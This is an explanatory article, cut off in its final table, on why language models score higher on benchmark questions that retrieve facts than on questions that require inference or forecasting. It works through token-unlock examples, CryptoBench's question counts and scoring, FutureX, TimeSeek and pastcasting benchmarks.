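# Retrieval versus prediction gaps in language-model benchmarks: why models can find facts yet fail to reason from them

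## What counts as finding a fact, and what counts as predicting from it?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to answer questions, summarise documents, translate and write code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks scored the same way for every model. Many benchmarks now test agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an agent as a system that can use tools and take actions to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. An agent with search tools writes a query, reads the pages it finds, searches again if they are not enough, and then answers.

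On several benchmarks, models have scored much higher on questions about recorded facts than on questions about what follows from those facts or what will happen next. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) called this a retrieval–prediction imbalance in *CryptoBench*, a benchmark of cryptocurrency questions. A retrieval task is a question whose answer the model can look up and report. A prediction task is a question whose answer the model has to infer, because it isn't recorded anywhere the model can look. The retrieval–prediction gap is the retrieval score minus the prediction score, in percentage points.

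Engineers use the word "inference" whenever a trained model produces any output, including a plain lookup. In ordinary English it means drawing a conclusion from facts, and only that sense matters for the gap.

### Where a model can find a fact

One example can illustrate all the distinctions. A crypto token is a digital asset that people trade on exchanges. The project behind it usually gives part of the supply to staff and early investors but bars them from selling it for a time. A vesting schedule sets the dates when this restriction ends, and each release is called an unlock. *From Locked to Liquidity*, a study of more than 16,000 unlocks by the trading firm Keyrock, reports that most projects publish the schedule early on. Suppose Token A has an unlock next week equal to 10% of the tokens now in circulation. The simplest question is a lookup of the unlock's date and size.

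A model can find an answer in its weights, in the prompt or, if it has a search tool, on the web. The weights are the numbers adjusted during training, and answering from them alone is called recall from weights. The prompt is whatever the user supplies along with the question, which may include a document containing the answer, such as a schedule. Engineers use the term retrieval-augmented generation for systems that draw on search results or a company database while composing an answer.

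These routes fail in different ways. *Who Keeps a Bubble Alive?* (Dong, Wang and Wu, 2026), an economics paper on token prices, recounts how the foundation behind the dYdX token announced in January 2023 that it would postpone the first release from 3 February to 1 December. A model whose training text ended in 2022 could recall the old date and be wrong. With the foundation's notice in the prompt, the same model would only have to read the new date. With a search tool, it would have to find the notice and choose it over older pages that still gave the February date.

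A model's skill at one way of getting facts is a poor guide to its skill at another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested fifteen models separately on recall from memory, web search and fidelity to a supplied document. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from memory, 73.2% with search and 62.1% with a document, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.2%, 63.9% and 74.2% (newer models have since replaced both). Gemini therefore led by 33 points from memory but trailed by 9 with search. This reversal is better evidence than the difference between one model's scores, because both models faced the same questions within each subtest. The questions differ between subtests, and the researchers filtered them for difficulty in different ways, so Claude's higher score with search does not measure how much search helped it.

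### Three meanings of prediction

Prediction, like retrieval, covers several skills. Guo and colleagues use the term for basic inference, calculation and predictive judgement, and a model can be good at one of these but bad at another.

Deduction means working out what the given facts already imply. Suppose 200 million of Token A's tokens are in circulation and the unlock adds 20 million, for a total of 220 million. An investor who holds 2.2 million tokens then has 1.0% of the circulating supply, down from 1.1%. The 1.0% figure is certain given those facts, even if nobody has ever written it down.

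Applying a rule to a new case takes a little more. Keyrock sorts unlocks by size and calls those between 5% and 10% of supply "large" and those above 10% "huge". Under that rule a release of exactly 10% is large, but the firm's own worked example counts it as huge, so even a simple rule can leave room for judgement at the edge. A looser rule from economics holds that extra supply pushes a price down if demand stays the same. That rule is enough to answer Guo and colleagues' example question, which is whether a 10% unlock, as a single event, makes the short-term pressure on the price more likely "bullish" (upward) or "bearish" (downward). The expected answer is presumably bearish. The question concerns only the direction in which one event pushes the price, although it sounds like a forecast, so the answer would not be wrong if the price rose next week for some other reason.

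*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested rule application on a much larger scale. Experts wrote contexts containing material that models could not have learned in training, such as the legal system of an invented country, and set tasks that required using it. Ten leading models solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. Most tasks required deduction, applying a stated rule to a case. The hardest group required induction, inferring a rule from cases, because the models had to find patterns in experimental data or work inside a simulated environment. They solved an average of 11.8% of these tasks.

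A forecast concerns an event whose outcome is unknown when the model answers. For example, a model cannot deduce whether Token A will be worth less a month after the unlock. Tokenomist's *Unlock Price Impact*, a data vendor's analysis of 236 unlocks, found that the token's price was lower a month later in 72.5% of cases. Most of that fall came from the wider market and the kind of token that schedules large unlocks. Compared with similar tokens without an unlock, established tokens showed a median difference of −2.57%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while newly listed ones showed −16.02%.

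Even specialists disagree about how prices move around token unlocks. Keyrock found the worst falls around unlocks for a project's own team, whereas Tokenomist found that large releases to insiders did less damage than releases to others. For ApeCoin, Keyrock reports a 77% fall over seven months of monthly releases to the team. Tokenomist reports mostly positive price movement around the monthly unlocks, with an average gain of about 16% in the fifteen days before them. Both can be right because they measure over different periods. A forecasting question therefore has to specify the period and the standard of comparison before anyone can grade the answer.

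Knowing when tokens will be released is not enough to predict their price, because traders also know the date and many sell early. DYDX rose by as much as 21% in January 2023 on news that its release was delayed. It fell 7% in late November, days before the postponed release, while a broad crypto index fell 1.5%. Dong and colleagues point out that insiders may keep their tokens even when they are allowed to sell, and that several mechanisms would produce the same price movements.

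So failure at one of these tasks is weak evidence of failure at another. A model may calculate the 220 million correctly and still get the forecast wrong because a large buyer turned up. A model that has never seen a vesting schedule could answer "lower" every time and be right in nearly three quarters of Tokenomist's cases.

The skills are somewhat related. In *TFRBench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting series of numbers over time, models whose reasoning scored higher also made smaller forecasting errors. This correlation across models comes from one kind of forecasting and may not hold for others. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that models' ability to forecast social, political and economic events varied sharply with the subject and the wording of the prompt. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models forecast worse in the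 cases that matter most.

### Most questions mix finding and inferring

Few questions involve only finding facts or only predicting from them. To compute Token A's new supply, a model that hasn't been given the figures must first find out how many tokens are in circulation. Some search tests also require more than finding facts. One question in the FACTS search set requires the model to identify three boxers from the 1960 Olympics, find each one's birth year, and add the three years together. The benchmark counts this as search, but an addition error makes the answer wrong just as a failed query would.

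*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval from reasoning by how much work it takes to get from the available information to the answer. Retrieval needs little or no transformation of what the model finds or recalls, while reasoning needs intermediate steps such as calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing state. The paper treats the two as ends of a continuum and labels a benchmark by whichever dominates in most of its questions.

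Researchers can keep the facts the same and change only what the question requires. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) describes paired prompts that draw on the same facts about a country, its capital and its continent. One prompt might ask for the capital of Kenya, and the other for the continent of the country whose capital is Nairobi. Similarly, the Token A questions are all based on one unlock.

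A question can also move along the continuum without a change in its wording. Answering whether DYDX would rise in the last week of January 2023 required a forecast at the start of that week, but only a lookup once the week was over. Designers of a forecasting test that uses past events therefore have to keep the outcomes out of both the model's training text and its search results. Similarly, a question meant to test rule application can become a lookup if a model with web access finds an article that calls the coming unlock bearish and copies the verdict.

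### How tests keep score

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and it depends on how a test treats refusals to answer. On the memory questions in the FACTS suite, OpenAI's o3 had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5, 57.0% against 55.7%. But GPT-5 declined to answer far more often, and it was right on 64.3% of the questions it attempted, compared with 58.2% for o3.

Long answers rarely match a reference answer word for word, so many researchers leave the marking to a second language model, which acts as judge and follows a written scheme, or rubric. The judge that Guo and colleagues used awards each answer between 0 and 3 points. For *N* questions the score is

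$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points earned}}{3N} \times 100\%.$$

Five answers worth 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points earn 9 out of 15, or 60%. Strict accuracy would be 40%, because only two answers are completely correct. An answer that shows some understanding but is ultimately wrong earns one point, so a model that earned one point on every question would score 33% without getting anything right.

Forecasts need another measure, because a forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance has not necessarily made a mistake if it doesn't happen. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 in the *Monthly Weather Review*, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An 80% forecast that Token A will fall scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it falls and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are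 better, and a forecaster who says 50% every time gets 0.25.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. If 100 forecasts are made with 70% confidence, about 70 should come true. A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. Someone who gave each of the 236 unlocks in Tokenomist's sample a 72.5% chance of closing lower would be perfectly calibrated on that set, with a Brier score of about 0.20, but would have no idea which tokens were going to fall.

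The gap itself is a subtraction:

$$\text{gap} = \text{retrieval score} - \text{prediction score}.$$

A model that scores 60% on retrieval tasks and 36% on prediction tasks has a gap of 24 points. Both scores have to use the same measure, since subtracting a Brier score from an accuracy is meaningless. Even then, the same gap can have different causes. Suppose a model finds any given fact 60% of the time, each prediction task requires two facts, and finding one doesn't affect the chance of finding the other. If the model never guesses and never draws a wrong conclusion, it will find both facts and predict correctly in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of cases, so the whole gap comes from retrieval failures. Another model could get the same two scores by having every necessary fact in the prediction tasks but reasoning badly from them, and a third could get them because chance decided many of the outcomes.

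Dou and colleagues observe that benchmarks that give models search tools seldom show whether a wrong answer came from a bad search or from an inability to use what the search returned. To separate these causes, researchers have to control the knowledge available to the model. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) describes one such test, KRUX, which keeps the knowledge constant across the models it tests.

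## What did the study that named the imbalance find?

The term "retrieval–prediction imbalance" comes from a small test by Guo and colleagues, a group led from Princeton University. They asked ten models 50 questions about cryptocurrency in a round covering 12 October to 11 November 2025. The third version of their paper is dated 8 December 2025, and a later version has different figures for some of the same results.

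### Fifty questions in four groups

Crypto analysts, blockchain investigators and traders wrote the questions. With each question, they supplied a reference answer, the steps leading to it and links to the sources. A second expert then tried each question without seeing the reference answer, and a third settled any disagreement. The group planned to refresh the set every month by putting new tokens, wallet addresses and dates into the same templates, so that models would gain little from memorising old answers.

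The questions fall into four groups: simple retrieval, complex retrieval, simple prediction and complex prediction. Simple retrieval means finding one figure, such as the current 24-hour trading volume for a pair of currencies on Uniswap, an exchange that runs as software on a blockchain. Complex retrieval means collecting several related facts. In the paper's example, a model has to find the two wallets labelled as belonging to "key opinion leaders" among a token's ten largest holders and report how much each holds.

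Simple prediction covers a basic inference or judgement from one or a few facts. The question about a 10% token unlock is one example. In another, a wallet that has been inactive for a year moves 5,000 ether to the exchange Binance, and the model has to choose whether the most likely purpose is staking (locking up coins to earn rewards), selling or voting. A third is a yes-or-no question about whether a new investment scheme can keep paying 500% a year for more than a month.

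Complex prediction takes several steps and often several sources. In one example, a model must study a wallet's trades over the past seven days and forecast the number of purchases and sales in the coming week. In another, it must rate, from 1 to 5, the risk of depositing money with a lending service, given that a security audit found two medium-risk flaws and the market is falling.

Complex predictions like these are hard to mark. The question writer has to supply a reference answer when drafting the question, but nobody knows then how many trades the wallet will make, so the reference must be either an expert's estimate or a number added after the week ends. For the risk rating, no later event could show that 3 was right and 4 was wrong. *LATTICE* (Chan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of crypto assistants, classes CryptoBench as a "reasoning-based" test, which judges the quality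 of an analysis, rather than an "outcome-based" test, which uses investment returns or forecasting accuracy. If this classification is right, part of the prediction score measures agreement with experts rather than foresight.

The researchers tested the models in two ways. In the direct test, they gave each model the question and marked its reply. They ran every model, including Grok-4, through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, and also ran Grok-4 through its maker's website, a set-up they call Grok-4 (Web). They describe these as "online versions", and the models presumably had some access to current data, since today's trading volume could not be in their weights. In the second test, nine models worked inside SmolAgent, an open-source agent framework, with one tool that could search the web, open pages and extract text.

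A language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 by comparing it with the reference. It was given the full working as well as the conclusion. For prices and other numbers that move with the market, it accepted any value within 5% of the reference.

### What the models scored

GPT-5 had the most lopsided results. In the direct test it scored 58.8% on simple retrieval but under 7% on both kinds of prediction. It scored 41.2% over all retrieval questions and 6.25% over all prediction questions, a gap of 35 points. Guo and colleagues concluded that it was "excellent at finding specific facts but almost incapable of reasoning from them". "Excellent" overstates a score below 60% on single lookups, though no other model did better.

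Grok-4 (Web) was more even, scoring 54.9% on simple retrieval and 45.1% on complex retrieval. It also had the highest overall score, 44.0% compared with GPT-5's 30.0%. Unlike GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on prediction (16.7%) than on retrieval (10.8%), although both scores are poor.

Complexity also mattered. GPT-5 fell from 44.9% on simple questions to 17.3% on complex ones, and Grok-4 (Web) fell from 49.3% to 39.5%.

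### How few questions lie behind the percentages

The percentages in the third version are precise enough to work out how many questions each group contained. The counts that follow are derived from them, assuming that every answer earned a whole number of points, as the marking scheme implies.

Fifty questions worth 3 points each make 150 points. On simple retrieval, 58.8% is 30 points out of 51 and 54.9% is 28 out of 51, so that group had 17 questions. Grok-4 (Web)'s 45.1% on complex retrieval is 23 out of 51, which means another 17 questions. That makes 34 retrieval questions and leaves 16 for prediction, worth 48 points. GPT-5's scores then add up exactly:

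$$
\frac{30}{51} = 58.8\%, \qquad \frac{42}{102} = 41.2\%, \qquad \frac{3}{48} = 6.25\%, \qquad \frac{42 + 3}{150} = 30.0\%.
$$

No other division of the 50 questions reproduces the two retrieval groups' percentages. GPT-5's 44.9% on simple questions corresponds to 31 of the 69 points available on 23 questions, and its 17.3% on complex questions corresponds to 14 of the 81 points available on 27 questions. Each group includes 17 retrieval questions, which leaves 6 simple prediction questions and 10 complex ones.

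| | Simple retrieval | Complex retrieval | Simple prediction | Complex prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 17 | 17 | 6 | 10 |
| Points available | 51 | 51 | 18 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 30 (58.8%) | 12 (23.5%) | 1 (5.6%) | 2 (6.7%) |
| Grok-4 (Web) | 28 (54.9%) | 23 (45.1%) | 6 (33.3%) | 9 (30.0%) |

GPT-5's 6.25% is therefore 3 points out of 48. It earned one point on the simple predictions and two on the complex ones, so it got no prediction completely right and scored zero on 13 or 14 of the 16.

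So many zeros are odd if the model was finding facts and then reasoning badly from them. A model that understood every question, gathered relevant facts and always drew the wrong conclusion should have earned one point each time, or about 33%. The written scoring scheme gives zero to answers that are completely wrong, irrelevant or invented, and to missing answers. GPT-5 may have declined to make forecasts, as it often declined to answer the memory questions in the FACTS suite. It may have failed to find the wallet or market data it needed, or the judge may have been stricter than the written scheme. The scores alone don't show which of these happened, and only some of them involve a failure to reason.

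The three published examples of simple prediction have two, three and two possible answers, so a model choosing at random would get 44% of such questions completely right on average. In the later version's direct results, Grok-4 (Web) scored 35.2% on simple prediction and no other model scored above 18.7%. A move to an exchange often precedes a sale, so a model using that pattern should do better than chance on the Binance question. The live questions were therefore probably much harder than the examples. One template in the paper requires the model to name the three crypto assets likely to have the highest volumes of liquidations (forced closures of bets made with borrowed money) in the next 24 hours. A model could reason well about that question and still name the wrong assets.

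### How uncertain is a result on 16 questions?

A score on 16 questions could easily have been quite different with another 16. If a model gets none of 16 questions completely right, its true success rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as 21%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval.

The choice of questions is unlikely to explain all of GPT-5's 35-point gap. Even allowing for the widest spread of marks that its averages permit, the gap's 95% interval runs from about 14 to 56 points. For Grok-4 (Web), the derived prediction score is 15 points out of 48, or 31%, and the gap is 19 points. The gap's 95% interval, calculated in the same way, runs from about −10 to 48 points, so there may be no gap. Both intervals treat the questions as a random sample of their kind. They leave out errors by the judge and differences between runs, both of which would widen them.

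Gemini's reversed profile is much weaker evidence because it depends on one question. The model earned 11 of 102 points on retrieval (10.8%) and 8 of 48 on prediction (16.7%). With one fewer completely correct prediction answer, worth three points, it would have scored 10.4% on prediction, slightly below its retrieval score and in line with the pattern of the other models the paper highlights.

### The later version has different numbers

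The later version of the paper covers the same October–November round and includes a full table of scores for both tests. The table below shows the direct score before each arrow and the score inside the agent framework after it, in per cent. Grok-4 (Web) has only direct scores.

| Model | Simple retrieval | Complex retrieval | Simple prediction | Complex prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.8 → 35.6 | 32.4 → 21.3 | 6.3 → 8.4 | 5.9 → 6.2 |
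| Grok-4 Fast | 42.1 → 38.7 | 26.3 → 28.4 | 14.2 → 18.2 | 11.8 → 14.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5 → 34.1 | 24.7 → 20.5 | 11.3 → 9.8 | 8.9 → 7.1 |
| Grok-4 | 38.2 → 42.3 | 28.6 → 32.1 | 18.7 → 22.4 | 15.4 → 18.6 |
| Qwen3-Max | 35.6 → 36.2 | 22.1 → 25.8 | 12.5 → 16.5 | 9.7 → 12.8 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.8 → 30.8 | 19.4 → 18.6 | 10.8 → 12.3 | 8.2 → 9.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 31.2 → 28.2 | 17.8 → 16.4 | 9.4 → 11.6 | 7.3 → 8.4 |
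| DeepSeek R1 | 28.4 → 26.4 | 15.2 → 14.8 | 8.6 → 10.2 | 6.1 → 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.6 → 32.4 | 12.8 → 22.1 | 16.7 → 18.7 | 10.2 → 11.4 |
| Grok-4 (Web) | 54.9 | 45.1 | 35.2 | 28.6 |

Some of the direct scores match the third version exactly, including both retrieval scores for Grok-4 (Web) and GPT-5's 58.8%. Others differ, such as GPT-5's score on complex retrieval, which is 32.4% here but 23.5% when derived from the third version. Gemini's profile is no longer reversed. With the question counts derived above, its later scores average 17.7% on retrieval and 12.6% on prediction, a gap of 5 points in the usual direction.

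The later table also cannot be a more detailed breakdown of the earlier results. With the same question counts, its direct scores imply overall scores of 28.0% for Grok-4 and 17.1% for DeepSeek R1, while the third version reports 22.7% and below 13%. Some of the new figures could not come from marking 17 questions once. For example, Grok-4 Fast's 42.1% on simple retrieval would require a fractional score, between 21 and 22 points out of 51. Averaging over repeated runs or using a different set of questions could produce such a figure.

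Both versions show GPT-5's weakness in prediction, so that finding doesn't depend on which figures are correct. Only the third version supports the claim that some models predict better than they retrieve, and there the claim depends on about one question. The third version's numbers are at least consistent with one another, so they are the better basis for calculations about GPT-5 or Grok-4 (Web). The later table has more complete scores by group for the other models, but it is harder to interpret.

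### What changed when the models became agents

In the later table, the agent framework made six of the nine models worse at simple retrieval. GPT-5 lost the most, falling from 58.8% to 35.6%. Eight of the nine improved on both kinds of prediction, mostly by one to four points.

GPT-5's gap on simple questions therefore shrank from about 53 points to 27, but almost all of the change came from worse retrieval. The model's prediction score on these questions rose by just two points, so the smaller gap is not evidence that the framework largely repaired its reasoning.

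The rankings also changed between the two tests. In the third version, GPT-5 came second overall in the direct test, while Grok-4 led the framework test with 28.0%, followed by Grok-4 Fast with 22.7% and Qwen3-Max with 21.3%. Guo and colleagues conclude that planning and using tools is a separate skill, and that a simple framework can limit the performance of a powerful model. Overall scores also depend heavily on the mix of questions, since about two thirds are retrieval.

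### How the agents went wrong

In their qualitative analysis, the researchers describe a "last mile" problem. Agents often took figures from outdated articles, whose text was easy to extract, when they should have used an official dashboard with live figures. They also struggled to read the interactive pages of specialist data sites, particularly those that track wallets and trades on decentralised exchanges, which run on blockchains without a central operator.

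Both are failures to find facts, but they can also ruin a prediction. To forecast a wallet's trades next week, a model first has to read last week's trades, and a model that cannot operate the page showing them has no data to reason from. Such failures would also explain the many zeros better than poor reasoning does.

The scores by subject fit this explanation. Nearly all the models did badly on wallet activity and data from decentralised exchanges, and the best models scored highest in a mixed category that relied less on specialist sources. The paper's main example of complex prediction is about a wallet. If many of the 16 prediction questions were about wallets, the test would have measured access to wallet data as well as the ability to predict. A fairer comparison would pair retrieval and prediction questions about the same wallet.

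### Is the weakness in the models' architecture?

Besides reporting a gap, Guo and colleagues suggest that Gemini's profile may reflect "different architectural strengths", and they call for "domain-specific prediction architectures". A model's architecture is the design of its network, which determines how its layers process and pass on information. It does not include the text the model learned from, the later training that shaped its answers, or the tools it can use.

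The study cannot isolate the effect of architecture because the ten entries differ in all of these ways at once. To test the claim, researchers would have to train models with different architectures on the same data and give them the same tools, or at least examine one model's internal computations while it answers.

The study's closest thing to a controlled comparison counts against the claim. Grok-4 scored 22.7% overall through OpenRouter and 44.0% through its maker's website. In the later table, switching to the website raises its score from 18.7% to 35.2% on simple prediction and from 15.4% to 28.6% on complex prediction. The website may have used different settings or instructions as well as better search, so it is unclear which of these helped. But if both routes used the same model, as the shared name suggests, changes outside the model nearly doubled its prediction scores.

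*When Hallucination Costs Millions* (2025), a separate crypto benchmark, also found that tools matter a great deal. It tested 17 models on 178 tasks tied to fixed dates. Without tools, every model scored between 12% and 28%. With tools, GPT-5 reached 67.4%, while junior human analysts scored 80%. The scores are not comparable with CryptoBench's because the tasks differ, and they do not separate retrieval from prediction.

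Inside the agent framework, all nine models had the same tool, and every one scored lower on both kinds of prediction than on either kind of retrieval. The regularity of this pattern is the best argument for a weakness in the models themselves. The models came from six developers, so a flaw in one company's training cannot explain it. But they also answered the same questions, so the pattern would be just as regular if the prediction questions were harder or if chance decided many of the answers. Giving the models last week's trades before asking for the forecast would at least have ruled out failed searches.

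### What came after

The later version of the paper still reports only the October–November 2025 round, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Repeating the test each month would have enlarged the sample, since twelve rounds with the same mix of questions would contain 192 prediction questions.

Later crypto benchmarks have had other aims. Chan and colleagues tested six commercial crypto assistants on 1,200 queries written by a language model. Another model scored the replies on six qualities, including clear explanation and the handling of uncertainty, without reference answers. A high score means that a reply looks useful to someone making a decision, but a forecast can score well and still turn out wrong. *CryptoAnalystBench*, from February 2026, is closer to the "last mile" problem. It uses 198 queries from a working product to study how models fail when they combine dozens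 of documents and tool outputs in one long answer.

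## How well do models forecast real events when they can search?

CryptoBench had only 16 prediction questions, some of which had no outcome to check the answer against. Larger benchmarks test agents on hundreds of real events and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. On these benchmarks, search usually improves a model's forecasts, but models sometimes forecast worse after reading the news.

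### How FutureX makes its questions

*FutureX* (2025), a live benchmark led by ByteDance's Seed research team, tests how well models predict events up to a week away. The outcomes don't exist yet, so models can't recall them from training or find them by searching.

The researchers began with 2,008 websites and kept 195, including news sites, official statistics, entertainment charts, financial data and prediction markets. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price is an estimate of the event's probability. For most of the sites that aren't prediction markets, a language model drafted a question template and a person checked it. In one template, the question is which car will hold a given rank in a given chart on the Chinese website Dongchedi on a given date, and a program fills in the rank, chart and date each time. The 61 daily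 and 71 weekly templates produce 498 open-ended questions a week.

Questions from prediction markets need more filtering. The team collected 487 for the last week of July 2025 and removed those that were harmful or a matter of opinion, which left 193. It then dropped most of the yes-or-no questions, because a coin toss gets half of them right, and kept 36.

Each day the program gives every system the new questions, with a limit of 30 minutes per question. After the date has passed, it gets the result from the source website and scores the answers.

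### Four levels and their scoring rules

FutureX sorts its questions into four levels and gives the harder ones more weight in the overall score.

| Level | Kind of question | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One answer from fewer than four options | Will the price of ether go up or down on 20 August? | 10% |
| 2 | Many options, possibly several right answers | Who will win the mountains prize in the Tour de France? | 20% |
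| 3 | Open-ended, about something that changes little | Which films will be in a ticketing site's top ten? | 30% |
| 4 | Open-ended, about something volatile | How much will investors buy through the Shanghai–Hong Kong stock link that day? | 40% |

Level 1 answers are marked right or wrong. For level 2, the paper gives two different rules. In its description of the levels, a missing answer halves the score and a wrong one reduces it to zero. Its formula is the more forgiving F1 score, which is twice the number of right options chosen, divided by the number of options chosen plus the total number of right options. If A and B are right and a model picks A, B and C, it scores 80% under the formula but zero under the description. The formula is probably the real rule, because *Diverse by Reasoning* (Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reused the benchmark's scoring function unchanged and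 reports that it applies F1.

Levels 3 and 4 ask for rankings and numbers. A ranking earns full marks only if every item is in the right place. Otherwise it earns 80% of the share of items that belong in the list, so a top ten with eight of the right films scores 64%. For a number, the score is

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left(\frac{\text{outcome} - \text{forecast}}{\sigma}\right)^2\right),$$

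where σ is the standard deviation of the figure over the past seven days, a measure of how much it has been moving. An error of half σ earns 75%, and an error of σ or more earns nothing. This is a severe rule. If the outcome varied randomly around a known average, following a normal curve with that same σ, a forecaster who always named the average would still score only about 48%.

### Results in mid-2025

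The team tested 25 systems on events from 20 July to 3 August 2025. Eight were models without tools, seven were commercial chatbots with search, eight were open-source agents, and two were commercial deep research agents, which read many pages and compile a report. Grok-4 with search came first overall, followed by Gemini's deep research agent, o4-mini with search, and ByteDance's own Doubao Seed1.6 with search.

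Scores were much lower on levels 3 and 4 than on levels 1 and 2. On the two easier levels, models without search could reach about 60%, and one of them, Doubao, beat several agents that could search, including both deep research agents. On level 3, systems with search did much better than those without. On level 4, even the strongest systems often scored zero.

Forty professionals from accounting firms, consultancies and investment banks also answered 300 of the benchmark's questions. They outscored the agents on levels 1, 3 and 4, but some models beat them on level 2, where people may struggle to compare many options. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different sets of questions. In a separate test on S&P 500 companies' results for the second quarter of 2025, the best models predicted 37.5% of revenue figures and 32.3% of earnings figures more accurately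 than Wall Street analysts' consensus.

### What the levels can and cannot separate

FutureX takes the falling scores as confirmation that its levels track complexity. But several things change between levels at once, so the drop doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from reasoning. From level 1 to level 3, the agent goes from choosing among two or three options to writing its own answer, and it has to find more information. Level 4 adds volatility. Random guessing is right half the time when there are two options, but it would almost always score zero on a forecast of a day's stock purchases.

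Level 3 is hardly a test of prediction. According to the paper, a thorough search should lead to the right answer when the facts change so little, and an agent that copies yesterday's film chart should do well. Comparing level 3 with level 4 is more informative, because both are open-ended and meant to need strong search skills. Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice*, a page of collected results, lists five agent frameworks all running on GPT-5.4. All five scored 12 to 17 points lower on level 4 than on level 3. The best of them, Milkyway, fell from 63.1% to 45.9%. Volatility would lower the score of even a forecaster that reasoned well, so bad reasoning could explain only part of this drop.

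Changing the framework affected scores about as much as changing the level. With the same underlying model, the five frameworks' overall scores ranged from 45.3% to 60.9%. The two best frameworks scored higher on level 2 than on level 1, so a higher level isn't always harder.

### Could the agents find the answer once it existed?

FutureX also reports a small test that comes close to measuring the retrieval–prediction gap directly. Models answered each of 30 questions from levels 1 and 2 twice, first as a forecast before the event and then as a lookup a week after it.

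Grok-4 was clearly the best at looking up outcomes. Tencent's Hunyuan was also good at this but much worse at forecasting, and the researchers infer that its reasoning was weak. The scores alone don't establish this, since an outcome can be easy to look up but hard for anyone to predict.

The open-source agents had more basic trouble with search. Once the outcomes were known, the SmolAgent framework scored markedly higher with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with the other models it improved little or not at all, and in some cases it got worse. An agent that cannot find a published result is unlikely to have found the scattered evidence it needed a week earlier. Some commercial agents also struggled to find recent information. The deep research agent built on Alibaba's Qwen3 never had the latest score of an esports match when asked ten minutes after a game had ended, though the team tried only five cases.

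In SmolAgent's logs for levels 1 and 2, higher scores went with more tool calls, more reliable sources and more comprehensive research plans, while lower scores went with longer reasoning by the main agent. These are correlations, and hard questions may have led to the longer reasoning. DeepSeek V3 sometimes skipped the research. For example, when asked what price ether would reach in late July, it wrote its final answer into the plan before searching.

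### When search helps and when it hurts

To measure what search adds, researchers have to run the same model on the same questions with and without it. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) did this for ten models on 150 yes-or-no markets from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. Each model forecast each market at five points, from just after it opened to just before it closed, making 15,000 forecasts in total with and without search. The search tool was set to return only pages from before the forecast date, and the models never saw the market price.

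Lee and colleagues compared each model with the market using the Brier skill score:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{model's Brier score}}{\text{market's Brier score}}.$$

A positive score means the model beat the market. Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the best overall score, −0.068, so its average squared error was about 7% larger than the market's.

Search raised the overall skill of all ten models, by between 0.14 and 0.59. Without search, when the models relied on recall from their weights, GPT-5.2 forecast better than Claude, scoring −0.392 to Claude's −0.588 (both calculated by subtraction from the published tables). With search, GPT-5.2 reached only −0.252 and Claude overtook it.

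Models did worse with search in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and checkpoint. Search helped all ten models on economic indicators and sports, but seven did worse with it on politics and six did worse on science and technology. On politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (−0.005) but fell far behind with it (−0.484).

If a forecaster weighs evidence correctly, more evidence should not make their forecasts worse on average. Forecasts that get worse with search are therefore a sign that the model misjudged which pages to trust or what they imply. But Lee and colleagues tested only 30 markets per subject and give no confidence intervals, so chance could explain the smaller declines.

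Karkar and Chopra saw a similar pattern when they, rather than the models, did the searching. They gave four models 150 questions about events from the first half of 2025, 25 on each of six subjects, first without any documents and then with up to ten news snippets. Without the snippets, accuracy was 84–88% on geopolitics but 40–56% on finance. The snippets raised every model's accuracy on finance, and GPT-4.1 improved from 40% to 68%. On technology, three of the four models got worse and GPT-5 stayed the same. Each question is worth four percentage points, so the small changes mean little, but DeepSeek-R1's fall from 68% to 40% on entertainment is harder to dismiss.

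Their examples show two kinds of error. One question asked whether applications for a programme called MATS would open in March. Without news, the model correctly took MATS to be an academic programme and answered yes. It changed its answer to no after reading snippets that were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials. The search had returned the wrong pages, though the model could have noticed. Another question asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. The model correctly answered no, but switched to yes after reading headlines that such tariffs were likely. These pages were about the right subject, but the model treated possible tariffs as if they had already been decided.

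### How agents compared with people and markets in 2026

Newer models have replaced all of these. The largest recent comparison is *Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3)* by FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents. It has 2,386 questions, dated late April or May 2026, about events in the months that followed. The agents search a copy of the web saved before the outcomes were known, so researchers can test new models on old questions. This method is called pastcasting. The table gives Brier scores for some of the agents on the 2,015 yes-or-no questions, from tests between June and August 2026.

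| Agent | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's combination of several agent runs | 0.112 | 0.103–0.120 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.116 | 0.107–0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.130 | 0.121–0.139 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.137 | 0.130–0.144 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.139 | 0.131–0.146 |
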